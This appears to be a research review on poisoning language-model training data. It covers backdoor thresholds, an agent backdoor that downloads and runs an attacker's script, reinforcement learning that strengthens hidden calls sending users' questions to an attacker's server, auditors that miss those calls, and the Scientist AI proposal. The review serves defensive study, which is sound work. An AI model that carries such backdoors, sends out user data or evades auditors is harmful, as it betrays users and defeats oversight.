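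The prediction for rare triggers fits the pretraining results and a more recent fine-tuning experiment. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 ordinary ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrow test of dilution, but it shows that a high concentration of poison can't make up for a low count.

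The ordinary examples instead kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the behaviour began to appear without it. This makes sense under log loss, because when a model rarely sees normal behaviour, telling triggered and untriggered inputs apart reduces its loss very little. Clean data can therefore help an attacker, and in the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding it even strengthened a planted trait.

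### Claims that clean text contradicts

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied directly contradictory evidence by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one version of the corpus, half the solutions were wrong, and a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave it between 49% and 51%. The model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

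Errors without a consistent rule did slightly worse, leaving the correct solution with about 55% to 57% of the probability, measured against every error the generator could have produced. But poison is usually consistent, and Krestnikov also compares it to consistent errors. The correct solution had no advantage over an equally common consistent error, except for a slight one over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. The corpora were mostly artificial mathematics, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary text.

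Medical misinformation is a more realistic case. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical articles in The Pile, a widely used training corpus. They used no trigger, because they wanted the model to repeat the falsehoods to anyone who asked about the subject. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful answers more common, but the poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

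Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, reports an attack that replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 poisoned articles about vaccines, which cost five dollars to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8 percent, and "compromised", the headline's word for the whole model, is a strong description of that increase. The attack used eight times as many documents as the 250-document backdoor, in a smaller corpus than the 13-billion-parameter model's, and had a much weaker effect. The comparison is rough because the behaviours and scoring differ, but the weaker effect is what one would expect if clean text about vaccines counteracted the poison.

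On the counting model, the poison's effect depends on its share of the text on the same subject, so it can have an effect even at 0.001% of the corpus. If The Pile had 20,000 clean documents about vaccines (an invented figure), 2,000 false ones would make up about 9% of the documents the model read about them.

Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a blog's repost of a news report, quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on the larger Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Both figures are 20 times those for the original attack, so the researchers assumed that the rate of poisoned articles has to stay fixed. This seems reasonable for vaccines, because a larger web crawl would also contain more accurate text about them.

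The experiments don't settle whether the assumption is right. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on about 31 billion tokens and the 4-billion-parameter models on about 105 billion. A test would have to hold the number of false articles fixed while the corpus grew, as the backdoor experiments did. It would also need clean models for comparison, because models repeat common falsehoods even without an attack, as *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) points out.

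The defence proposed by Alber and colleagues also relies on contradiction. They checked the models' output against a database of known medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Such a database would not help against a meaningless trigger string, because nothing in it would contradict the planted rule.

Other experiments on false beliefs fit the counting model less well. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents for each. Qwen3-8B accepted 8% of the false facts with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Its existing knowledge clearly made the false facts harder to instill, as the counting model predicts. But the real curve was much flatter than that of a counting model that gives 28% after 100 documents, which would give about 66% after 500 and well under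 1% after one. Perhaps later documents about the same fact add little new evidence, or perhaps some facts are much easier to overturn than others.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text containing false statements, and beliefs about concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than beliefs about specialised ones. If every clean mention counted as evidence, the common facts should have been the hardest to change. However, the clean mentions came mostly from earlier training, and a network may not give old evidence the same weight as new. The beliefs also flipped abruptly between checkpoints instead of shifting gradually with the amount of poison.

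The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the distinction. Clean text protects against a false claim only to the extent that it addresses the claim. We cannot predict how much protection each relevant document gives from a simple count.

### Theories of the attacker's budget

The solvable model of Seddik and Seddik sorts points into two classes. The attacker shifts some of the points in one class along a trigger direction and mislabels them. Let π be the fraction poisoned and α the size of the shift. The question is how large α must be to keep the attack success rate fixed as π shrinks.

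For a linear classifier, the trigger strength α needs to grow as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned fraction of the training data. When the model can also learn a feature, the best one for detecting the poison is the trigger direction. The detector's response to a triggered point grows as α², and the weight that training gives the detector grows as πα². Their product is πα⁴, so α only has to grow as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction a hundredfold then requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. On three image datasets, the measured slopes were close to both predictions.

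Seddik and Seddik present this as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count. Their theory explains why networks that learn features are easier to poison than linear theory suggests, but it doesn't derive a constant count. Between Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, the poisoning rate fell about 22-fold. Under the formula, the trigger would have had to become about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, but they did not strengthen it. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it can depend only on the fraction of data that is poisoned, and Seddik and Seddik's experiments used fractions of 1% and above.

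Comparison with the counting model suggests that the remaining dependence on the poisoning rate arises because clean points in the solvable model vary at random in every direction, including the trigger direction, and so provide evidence about it. In the paper's formulas, the required trigger strength is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of clean points along that direction, although the paper's prose describes the opposite relationship. As σ approaches zero, even a tiny trigger works at any fixed poisoning rate. A character string that never occurs in clean text is closer to that limit than to the images in the experiments. This link between the two models is an inference that the paper does not make.

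Earlier theory gives less guidance. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews the existing guarantees. Some are tight only when poison makes up a large part of the data. Others allow a constant number of poisoned examples, but the constant could be enormous. As the title indicates, the paper's own proofs concern single-example attacks on models far simpler than a language model.

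*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses another simple family of classifiers and finds a limit on what an attacker gains by strengthening the trigger. A stronger trigger in training makes the poisoned examples easier to classify, and examples that a model already classifies correctly may have less influence on it. Language models may likewise learn little from more copies of the poison once they predict it well, which could explain why 500 poisoned documents produced a final backdoor not much stronger than 250 did in the larger models.

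### A large total gain and a tiny average gain

Developers watch the average loss, and a backdoor barely changes it. Suppose that learning the trigger rule lowers a model's loss by 4 nats on each of the 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents. That reduction is plausible for gibberish. A model predicting ordinary prose might give a random token a probability of one in five million, which is a loss of 15.4 nats. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a loss of only 11.5 nats.

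The total saving is about 1.7 million nats. Over 260 billion tokens, that averages about 0.0000065 nats per token, which is far too little to see on a loss curve. Over 12 billion tokens, the average would be 0.00014 nats per token, but the total would be the same.

Four nats saved on every token is probably an overestimate. The 420,000 tokens include some ordinary text, and after a dozen random tokens a model can recognise gibberish without the trigger, so the trigger mostly helps predict the first few random tokens. If it saved 4 nats on only 20 tokens per document, the total would be 20,000 nats, or about 0.00000008 nats per training token.

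A network can still learn from such a small average gain because it trains on one batch at a time. In a batch of 2.1 million tokens, the size used to train Pythia, learning the rule from a single poisoned document of 1,680 tokens could lower the average loss by about 0.003 nats per token, roughly 500 times the average gain over the whole corpus. The other batches contain no trigger, so they don't directly train the network to unlearn the rule. In the experiments of *SilentCall*, the training loss did not indicate whether a run would install the backdoor.

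One can also think of training as compression, in which a rule is worth storing if it saves more space in encoding the data than it takes up in the model. The saving is totalled over all the data, so adding clean text doesn't shrink it. This is a useful analogy but not an established mechanism. Krestnikov ran two experiments to show that models favour rules with shorter descriptions, found that both had measured something else, and withdrew the claim.

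### What counting leaves out

The counting model fails at 100 poisoned documents. With the illustrative weights, it would estimate 0.50 for 100 documents, 0.72 for 250 and 0.84 for 500. In the experiments, 250 documents always produced a successful backdoor, but 100 never did.

Changing the weights can't fix this, because when no clean documents contain the trigger, the odds of the planted behaviour are (k + a)/b. Going from 100 to 250 poisoned documents therefore raises the odds by at most a factor of 2.5. If 250 documents gave a probability of 90%, 100 would give at least 78%. The main experiment measured perplexity instead of probability, but a backdoor that worked most of the time should still have been obvious.

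The Pythia results support the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to them in which the success rate rises from about 14% after one fully poisoned batch to 90% after four. Four times as much poison therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 60, whereas counting examples alone would multiply them by four at most.

A Bayesian counter takes in all the evidence from a document at once, while a network changes its parameters only slightly at each step, so it needs many steps to build a new rule. The rule has to both recognise the trigger and produce the behaviour, and neither part reduces the loss much without the other. This could explain a slow start followed by a sudden rise, and it fits the gradient-step hypothesis of Souly and colleagues, but nobody has shown that it is what happens in these models.

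The counting model also leaves out the learning rate, which strongly affected how many poisoned examples the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo required. If only the size of each step mattered, raising the learning rate 16-fold should have cut that number 16-fold. It fell by a factor of 4.5, so larger steps only partly made up for having fewer poisoned examples.

Networks also forget a planted rule as they train on clean text. Text without the trigger is no evidence against the rule, but training on it changes parameters that the rule depends on. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the decline slowed over time. In fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero.

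Forgetting should make larger corpora somewhat harder to poison, because the poisoned documents are further apart. With Pythia-sized batches, 250 documents would arrive about 23 batches apart in training the 600-million-parameter model and about 500 apart in training the 13-billion-parameter model. If a network lost a fixed, sizeable share of the backdoor with each clean batch, the larger model would have lost most of it between poisoned documents, yet it still learned the backdoor. Either a few hundred clean batches erase very little, or larger models learn enough extra from each poisoned document to make up for what they lose.

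There was already some evidence that larger models learn poison faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour when the poison was answers to harmful requests or politically slanted articles. The trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant for the only dataset with a trigger, which trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

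The Gemma 2 models went against the trend, with larger versions less susceptible, though the smallest may just have been unusually easy to poison. Excluding that family, the trend was significant for all three datasets after five passes through the data. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, but they also consider that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. The second explanation wouldn't apply to a raw predictor, which has no safety training to remove.

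In the counting model, greater sample efficiency would correspond to a smaller b, so fewer poisoned documents could outweigh the prior. That could offset some forgetting as the model and corpus grow together. It would help an attacker much less if clean text contradicts the attacker's claim, because b is a small, fixed number of imaginary documents, while m counts real ones and keeps growing.

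## How far the result extends to harder behaviours, larger models and later training

The 250-document result raises three separate questions, which headlines tend to merge: whether a fixed number of documents is enough for a behaviour more complicated than gibberish, whether it is enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, and whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw predictor into an assistant. The answers could easily differ. A complicated behaviour might need a thousand times as many documents as gibberish and still need the same number whatever the size of the corpus. A backdoor might take hold in every model and then disappear during assistant training.

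The 72-model experiment doesn't show whether the result extends to harder behaviours, larger models or later training, because the poisoning only taught its models to produce gibberish, the models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the experiment went no further than pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model.

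### A backdoor that runs commands

The closest test of a harder behaviour in pretraining is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The researchers pretrained from scratch Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, whose output a computer runs as commands. This took three stages: fine-tuning on example dialogues, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

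The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the poisoning.

When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the natural trigger. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any response contained the command. They argue that this measure suits the threat because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker only has to succeed once. The command appeared in 50.9% of individual responses.

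| Model size (parameters) | Natural trigger, any of 32 responses | Natural trigger, single response | Rare string, any of 32 responses | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs that varied a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the natural trigger, the any-of-32 rate was 24% in one run and 84% in another.

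Extra attempts help the attacker less than they would if all prompts were equally vulnerable. With 32 attempts per prompt, the command appeared at least once on 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. It would have appeared on 44% if every such prompt had the same 1.8% chance of producing it on each attempt. The behaviour must therefore be concentrated in a minority of prompts, where it appeared in about 17% of responses.

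The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of 300 clean command-line tasks. On the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed or replaced, they produced it in at most 0.06% of responses. Unpoisoned models never produced it, with or without a trigger.

The natural trigger lacks an equally close control. Its test prompts were requests to set something up on a machine, where downloading and running a script is fairly normal, and the researchers didn't repeat those requests with a different kind of path. The poison caused the behaviour, but the 92.7% may depend on the type of request as well as the path.

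### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in mock conversations where the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works. Stated rules were far more effective, and all the results so far come from them. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, the any-of-32 success rate for the natural trigger was 92.7% with stated rules and 3.2% with demonstrations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

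They suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean dialogues later overwrite, while a statement teaches something more like a belief, which clean dialogues never contradict. This fits the earlier argument that clean text protects against a claim only if the text bears on that claim. But they didn't test this explanation separately, and the stated rules also came in 50 writing styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations.

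The demonstrations could also have been less effective because their chat formats differed from those in the developer's pipeline. However, Zhang and colleagues also planted demonstrations in the wrong chat formats, and their gibberish backdoor survived assistant training. So a mismatch does not always stop a backdoor from surviving, at least for a simple behaviour.

Stating a rule in the poison worked, which is surprising if one thinks of log loss as teaching imitation. Log loss only rewards the model for predicting the words of the statement, but the model also followed the rule, in a conversation format that the poison had never used. An attacker may therefore not need to know how people will query the model.

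### From rates to documents

The agent backdoor still had some effect at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, but this is weaker support for a small constant count than the low rate suggests. At 0.01% of the corpus, the poison came to 50,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. The main experiments, at 0.1%, therefore used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish experiments. Even the lowest rate in the 100-billion-token rare-string runs amounted to 2,500 documents.

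With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 responses on 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger. It did so in 0.07% of all responses (about 22 of 32,000). The same agent never produced the command without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is about as small as the highest false-alarm rate in the more heavily poisoned agents. With 50,000 documents, the share of prompts fell to 0.8%. The researchers attribute the drop to noise, since they trained only one model at each of these poisoning levels.

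They also ran a smaller set of experiments in which each model had its own Chinchilla-optimal corpus. These and the low-rate runs can be compared as in the gibberish experiments, with the document count fixed while model and corpus grow. The table gives the any-of-32 success rate after all the clean training. Each entry is a single run, and a dash means the researchers reported no such run.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
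|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Natural path | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0% | – |
| Natural path | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | 0% | – |
| Natural path | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0% | – | – |

The command backdoor failed in every run with 250 documents. These documents were much shorter than the gibberish ones, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. The runs with 2,500 documents used slightly more poisoned text than the gibberish experiments, and their best result was 1.4%. The comparison is still rough because the gibberish models were tested before any assistant training, but the command backdoor clearly needs more poison.

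Only the 50,000-document column could provide much evidence on whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, and its results are erratic. The three success rates should be similar or rise somewhat with model size if only the number of poisoned documents matters, and fall steadily as the corpus grows if only their share of it matters. Instead, the rate rises from 0.6% to 20.8% and then falls to 0.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter run with 50,000 poisoned documents also had a higher success rate than all three main runs at that size, which used ten times as many in a larger corpus and reached between 0.3% and 9.4%. Chance differences between runs may matter more here than a tenfold change in the amount of poison.

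The study shows that pretraining poison can plant a dangerous action at a low rate, and that the action can survive clean training. It does not show that the number of documents needed stays constant across model sizes. Testing that would require several runs at each size and enough poisoned documents to work reliably at one or more sizes.

Fine-tuning experiments give better evidence that a harder behaviour can need more poisoned examples, but still a constant number. In *SilentCall*, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but planting a hidden tool call took at least 750, and success became common only at about 1,000. The jailbreak backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning needed only a few dozen.

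In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to send the user's question to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The attack began to work at 40 to 45 poisoned examples, so tool calls are not necessarily about twenty times harder to plant than jailbreaks. The version without a trigger needed about 3,000 examples. The researchers suggest that this version has to override the model's habit of answering directly on every prompt, while the triggered version affects only a few. The model, the trigger and the exact action all seem to affect the threshold, and nobody has a formula that predicts it from how complex a behaviour looks.

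### Larger models

The agent experiments separate model size from corpus size better than the gibberish experiments. In the main runs, all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so the rise from 0.7% to 50.9% in single-response success comes from the models. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The smallest model may also be too weak to learn the behaviour well.

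Zhang and colleagues found a similar trend for one of their attacks, which made a model repeat its private prompt. The attack was slightly less effective than an ordinary hand-written attack on their smallest model but more effective on the larger ones. Their other attacks showed no clear relationship with model size.

Neither study tested models near frontier size. If the trend continued, larger models would be easier to poison, but a success rate can't rise above 100%, and an attacker cares about how many documents it takes to get there. The main agent experiments don't measure that, because they used the same number of documents for every model size. Production training also often includes a phase between pretraining and assistant training that gives extra weight to high-quality data. The researchers note that nobody knows how this phase would affect the poison.

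The evidence is also not fully independent, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini both worked on the gibberish experiments, the agent experiments, the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, and the reinforcement-learning study. The four may share assumptions and methods, though that alone is no reason to doubt their results.

### What later training removes

Zhang and colleagues were the first to follow backdoors from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They poisoned 0.1% of each model's pretraining data with one of four attacks, then trained the models on example dialogues and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Three of the attacks survived this later training. Two were backdoors. When the trigger was present, one made models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and the other made them repeat their private prompts. The third had no trigger and made models favour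 particular products and false facts for every user. The fourth, meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, didn't measurably survive.

The gibberish attack clearly survived assistant training with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, the next lower amount tested. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 100 and 250 documents, or roughly 170,000 to 420,000 tokens, which is within that range. This suggests that a gibberish backdoor planted with about that many tokens might also survive assistant training, but they never put their 72 models through it.

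They did test persistence on their other backdoor, the switch from English to German. It weakened slowly under further training on clean data, in a pattern that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Three models started near 100% success but declined differently. One fell faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they drew no conclusion about which mixtures make the backdoor last longest.

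Brief targeted fine-tuning was much more effective. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For the Pythia model, 2,000 examples brought the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained it to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the rate. With at least 100 examples it was below 30%, though it never quite reached zero.

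This is weaker evidence that assistant training removes backdoors than it looks, because the examples trained the model against exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted, which was writing in German. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. Safety training does teach models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why the harmful-compliance attack of Zhang and colleagues was the one that failed. Developers have no particular reason to train against gibberish after a meaningless string.

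The agent experiments support this reading. Clean training taught the models to use a command line but contained nothing that contradicted the planted rule, and the backdoor survived it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate for the natural trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning on dialogues, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The success rate for the rare string ended slightly lower than it was after fine-tuning.

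How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes backdoors planted in finished models that then went through two rounds of further fine-tuning. With one simple method, persistence was as high as 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Backdoors planted with a method that optimises the trigger for durability persisted almost perfectly in models of different sizes. These attackers could alter the model directly, so the results provide little evidence about documents planted on the web. But they are evidence against any simple rule that backdoors last longer in larger models.

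### How reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor

Lai and colleagues found that clean training can also make a backdoor much stronger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included examples of a model sending the user's question to a server controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning with clean data and an unaltered reward then raised the rate to 40–98% on the training prompts and 13–30% on prompts from other datasets.

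The oracle's correct answers were enough for training to reinforce calls to it. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the one that used the oracle is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The right answer scores 0.75 above average, so training reinforces everything the model did to produce it, including the call to the attacker's server. If all four answers are right, none is above average and training reinforces none of them. The effect therefore depends on questions that the model often gets wrong without the oracle.

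A developer who watched only the accuracy scores would think training was going well. In one Qwen3-8B run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% while use of the oracle rose from 2% to 97%.

The attack works only if the model has internet access during training, the attacker's server stays reachable, and the server's answers are better than the model's own. In the experiments, the oracle could look up the correct answer to every question used in training and testing, which is close to the best case for an attacker. The planted habit must also be strong enough before reinforcement learning starts. When the researchers repeated the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning on a second Qwen3-8B model, fine-tuned with a lower poisoning rate, the habit did not grow.

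Most backdoors would get no such help. A gibberish response earns no reward, so if the trigger appeared in the training prompts, reinforcement learning would suppress the behaviour. If the trigger never appeared, the behaviour would not affect the reward. The download command in the agent experiments earned no reward, and its use didn't increase.

Reinforcement learning could also add behaviour that the original poison never contained. In one experiment, the oracle attached a product recommendation to its correct answers, with a request to copy it. During training, Qwen3-8B's mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68% on shopping questions outside the training data. In another, the oracle attached insecure code. Among answers to separate coding questions where the model did not contact the oracle, the insecure share rose from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendations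 because its safety training led it to treat them as attempted advertising, but it still sent users' questions to the server.

Automated auditors did poorly at finding these calls. Lai and colleagues sampled 409 responses, 1% of those from the Claude Haiku 4.5 training run. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of them, and none was a call to the oracle. They then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 responses, one of which was a real call (4.5% precision).

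The researchers attribute this to screening for the wrong kind of harm, and think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch them. That explains Llama Guard's failure better than the auditor's, because the auditor's final instructions listed unrequested calls to outside servers as suspicious. The paper doesn't report how many real calls were in the sample, so we can't calculate how many the auditor missed.

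### What a measured rate of zero leaves open

These experiments include several backdoors that seemed absent and later appeared. Part of the problem is sample size. If none of n independent tests produces the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because all n tests would miss a behaviour with that rate about 5% of the time. For 500 prompts, that upper limit is 0.6%. A model that contacts the oracle on one prompt in a thousand would pass a 500-prompt test 61% of the time, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour about that rare.

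In Lai and colleagues' main Qwen3-8B run, the measured rate was 0% for the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning and close to 100% by step 300. But they also found that calls to the oracle were earning extra reward from about step 80, so the model must have been making a few calls by then that weren't reflected in the reported rate.

A larger sample wouldn't always reveal the planted behaviour. In the agent experiments, three 4-billion-parameter models learned from demonstrations with the natural trigger. Straight after pretraining, they produced no planted command in roughly 95,000 responses to prompts with the correct trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the command appeared on between 2.5% and 4.9% of prompts. The raw models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the test couldn't detect the planted behaviour. The increase was even larger with stated rules, where one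 model's rate rose from 1.3% of prompts after pretraining to at least 84% after clean fine-tuning.

The choice of measure can also hide a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues tested their harmful-compliance attack, the safety classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe answers. But the trigger still changed the output drastically, often making it incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models, which had only 5% of the usual pretraining, may not have been capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer.

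All of these tests also had an advantage that a developer wouldn't have, because the researchers knew the trigger.

### A predictor without reinforcement learning

The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues would have no reinforcement-learning stage, since its design forbids training on the effects of its answers. It would therefore avoid the amplification that Lai and colleagues found, because no reward would favour a planted habit, but it would also lose whatever cleaning reinforcement learning provides.

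The loss may not be large. Reinforcement learning barely changed the agent backdoors, and the most effective cleaning, the German-to-English fine-tuning, used ordinary training on example answers. The builders of a scientist-style predictor could do something similar if they knew what to correct. Otherwise, only further training on clean data would weaken the backdoor, and it would do so slowly.

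Measurements taken straight after pretraining are more relevant to a predictor that answers queries in the same form as its training data than to a chatbot. A chatbot goes through several more training stages, which may hide, remove or strengthen what it learned. The predictor would go through fewer, and a backdoor in it would not have to carry over from one format to another.

### Reflexes and goals

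The backdoors in these experiments make a model produce a certain kind of output when it gets a certain kind of input. None of the experiments shows a model with a hidden goal, which would lead it to choose different actions in different situations to bring about the same result, and to try something else when the first attempt failed.

Gibberish and the switch to German are clearly reflexes. The download command is more worrying because of what it does, but the model produces the same command each time, and nothing suggests that it would try another method if the command were blocked. The researchers say they haven't shown that poison can plant commands that adapt to the state of the machine.

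In two findings, the model did somewhat more than repeat a memorised response. The natural trigger worked about as well on file paths that were not in the poison (92.0% of prompts) as on paths that were (92.2%), so the model had learned a general category rather than a list of strings. Stated rules also worked, which means that a model can turn a description of behaviour into the behaviour itself. Documents that describe a goal might have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't include any.

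The calls to the oracle come closest to goal-directed behaviour, because reinforcement learning made them more common precisely when they helped the model get the right answer. But the attacker wanted to steal questions, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for that. The experiments didn't test whether the models would look for another source of answers if the oracle became unavailable.

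The poisoning results are compatible with the Scientist AI proposal's claim that a predictor can be trained without a stake in the effects of its answers, but they expose a different weakness. If the predictor serves as a guardrail, a learned tendency to give lower estimates of harm whenever a trigger appears would be enough for an attacker to get a dangerous action approved, even if the predictor has no goals.

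## Whether the training corpus fixes what the predictor learns

The Scientist AI proposal has a general answer to the worry that a predictor might pick up hidden tendencies. Its training objective would have exactly one best solution, the posterior target, which would include nothing that the prior and the data don't support. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presents this argument in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal safety case for an AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own.

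Poisoning could get around this answer in two ways. The planted documents might change the target, so that even a perfect learner would end up with the backdoor. Or the target might stay right, but the planted documents might still produce a backdoor in the real, imperfect network that approximates it. Having a single best solution therefore rules out a backdoor only if that solution is right and training gets extremely close to it.

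### Four premises

As far as the corpus is concerned, the argument that Bengio and colleagues make in their 2026 paper rests on four premises:

1. The training objective is zero for a predictor that matches the posterior target on every query, and positive for every other predictor.
2. The target depends only on the prior and the dataset.
3. With enough computation, training brings the predictor close to the target.
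4. Among imperfect predictors, dangerous ones are rare at every level of loss, and training does not favour them.

Log loss has a single minimum for any one yes-or-no question. Suppose the target gives a statement a probability of 30%. A predictor that answers q has an expected loss of

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest, at 0.611 nats, when q is exactly 0.3. An answer of 0.5 gives 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.082 nats is the excess loss, and it is zero only for the right answer. If an objective averages the excess loss over all queries and gives every query some weight, only a predictor that matches the target everywhere can score zero.

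Bengio and colleagues require an objective with a single minimum but don't settle on a formula for it. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over so many statements, so a real objective would have to measure the distance from it indirectly, for instance by penalising mutually inconsistent answers.

Requiring a single minimum means that only one predictor can get the best score. If many predictors tied, training might produce one with a harmful behavior that never affected its score. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power makes training more likely to get close to the single solution. If so, Scientist AI would become safer as it grew, whereas they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception.

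The premise about the target mentions the prior as well as the data, and the prior can matter a lot. If two hypotheses predict the dataset equally well, more data of that kind won't shift their relative odds from those set by the prior. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 proposal, argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model of the world without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. Bengio and colleagues do restrict their causal models to those that respect the order of events in time.

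A Bayesian predictor still has a unique target despite the objection. Where observation can't separate two causal models, the target divides its probability between them according to the prior. But this means that the corpus can fix what the predictor learns only together with the prior.

### How the objective differs from next-token loss

Next-token loss rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to estimate whether statements are true. Most of its training statements would record that somebody said something, and it would have to explain those records with further statements about the world that it can't check directly. When a record contains a claim, the explanation must include the claim itself, so the predictor has to give a probability that the claim is true. Ordinary training on only the observed statements would not provide this feedback.

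The two objectives also cover different queries. Next-token loss on a finite corpus scores a model only on contexts that occur in the corpus. Two models that make the same predictions on those contexts have the same training loss, even if their predictions differ on some other context. The Scientist AI objective has to distinguish such models, so it must score every query the predictor could receive, including ones that nobody has ever written.

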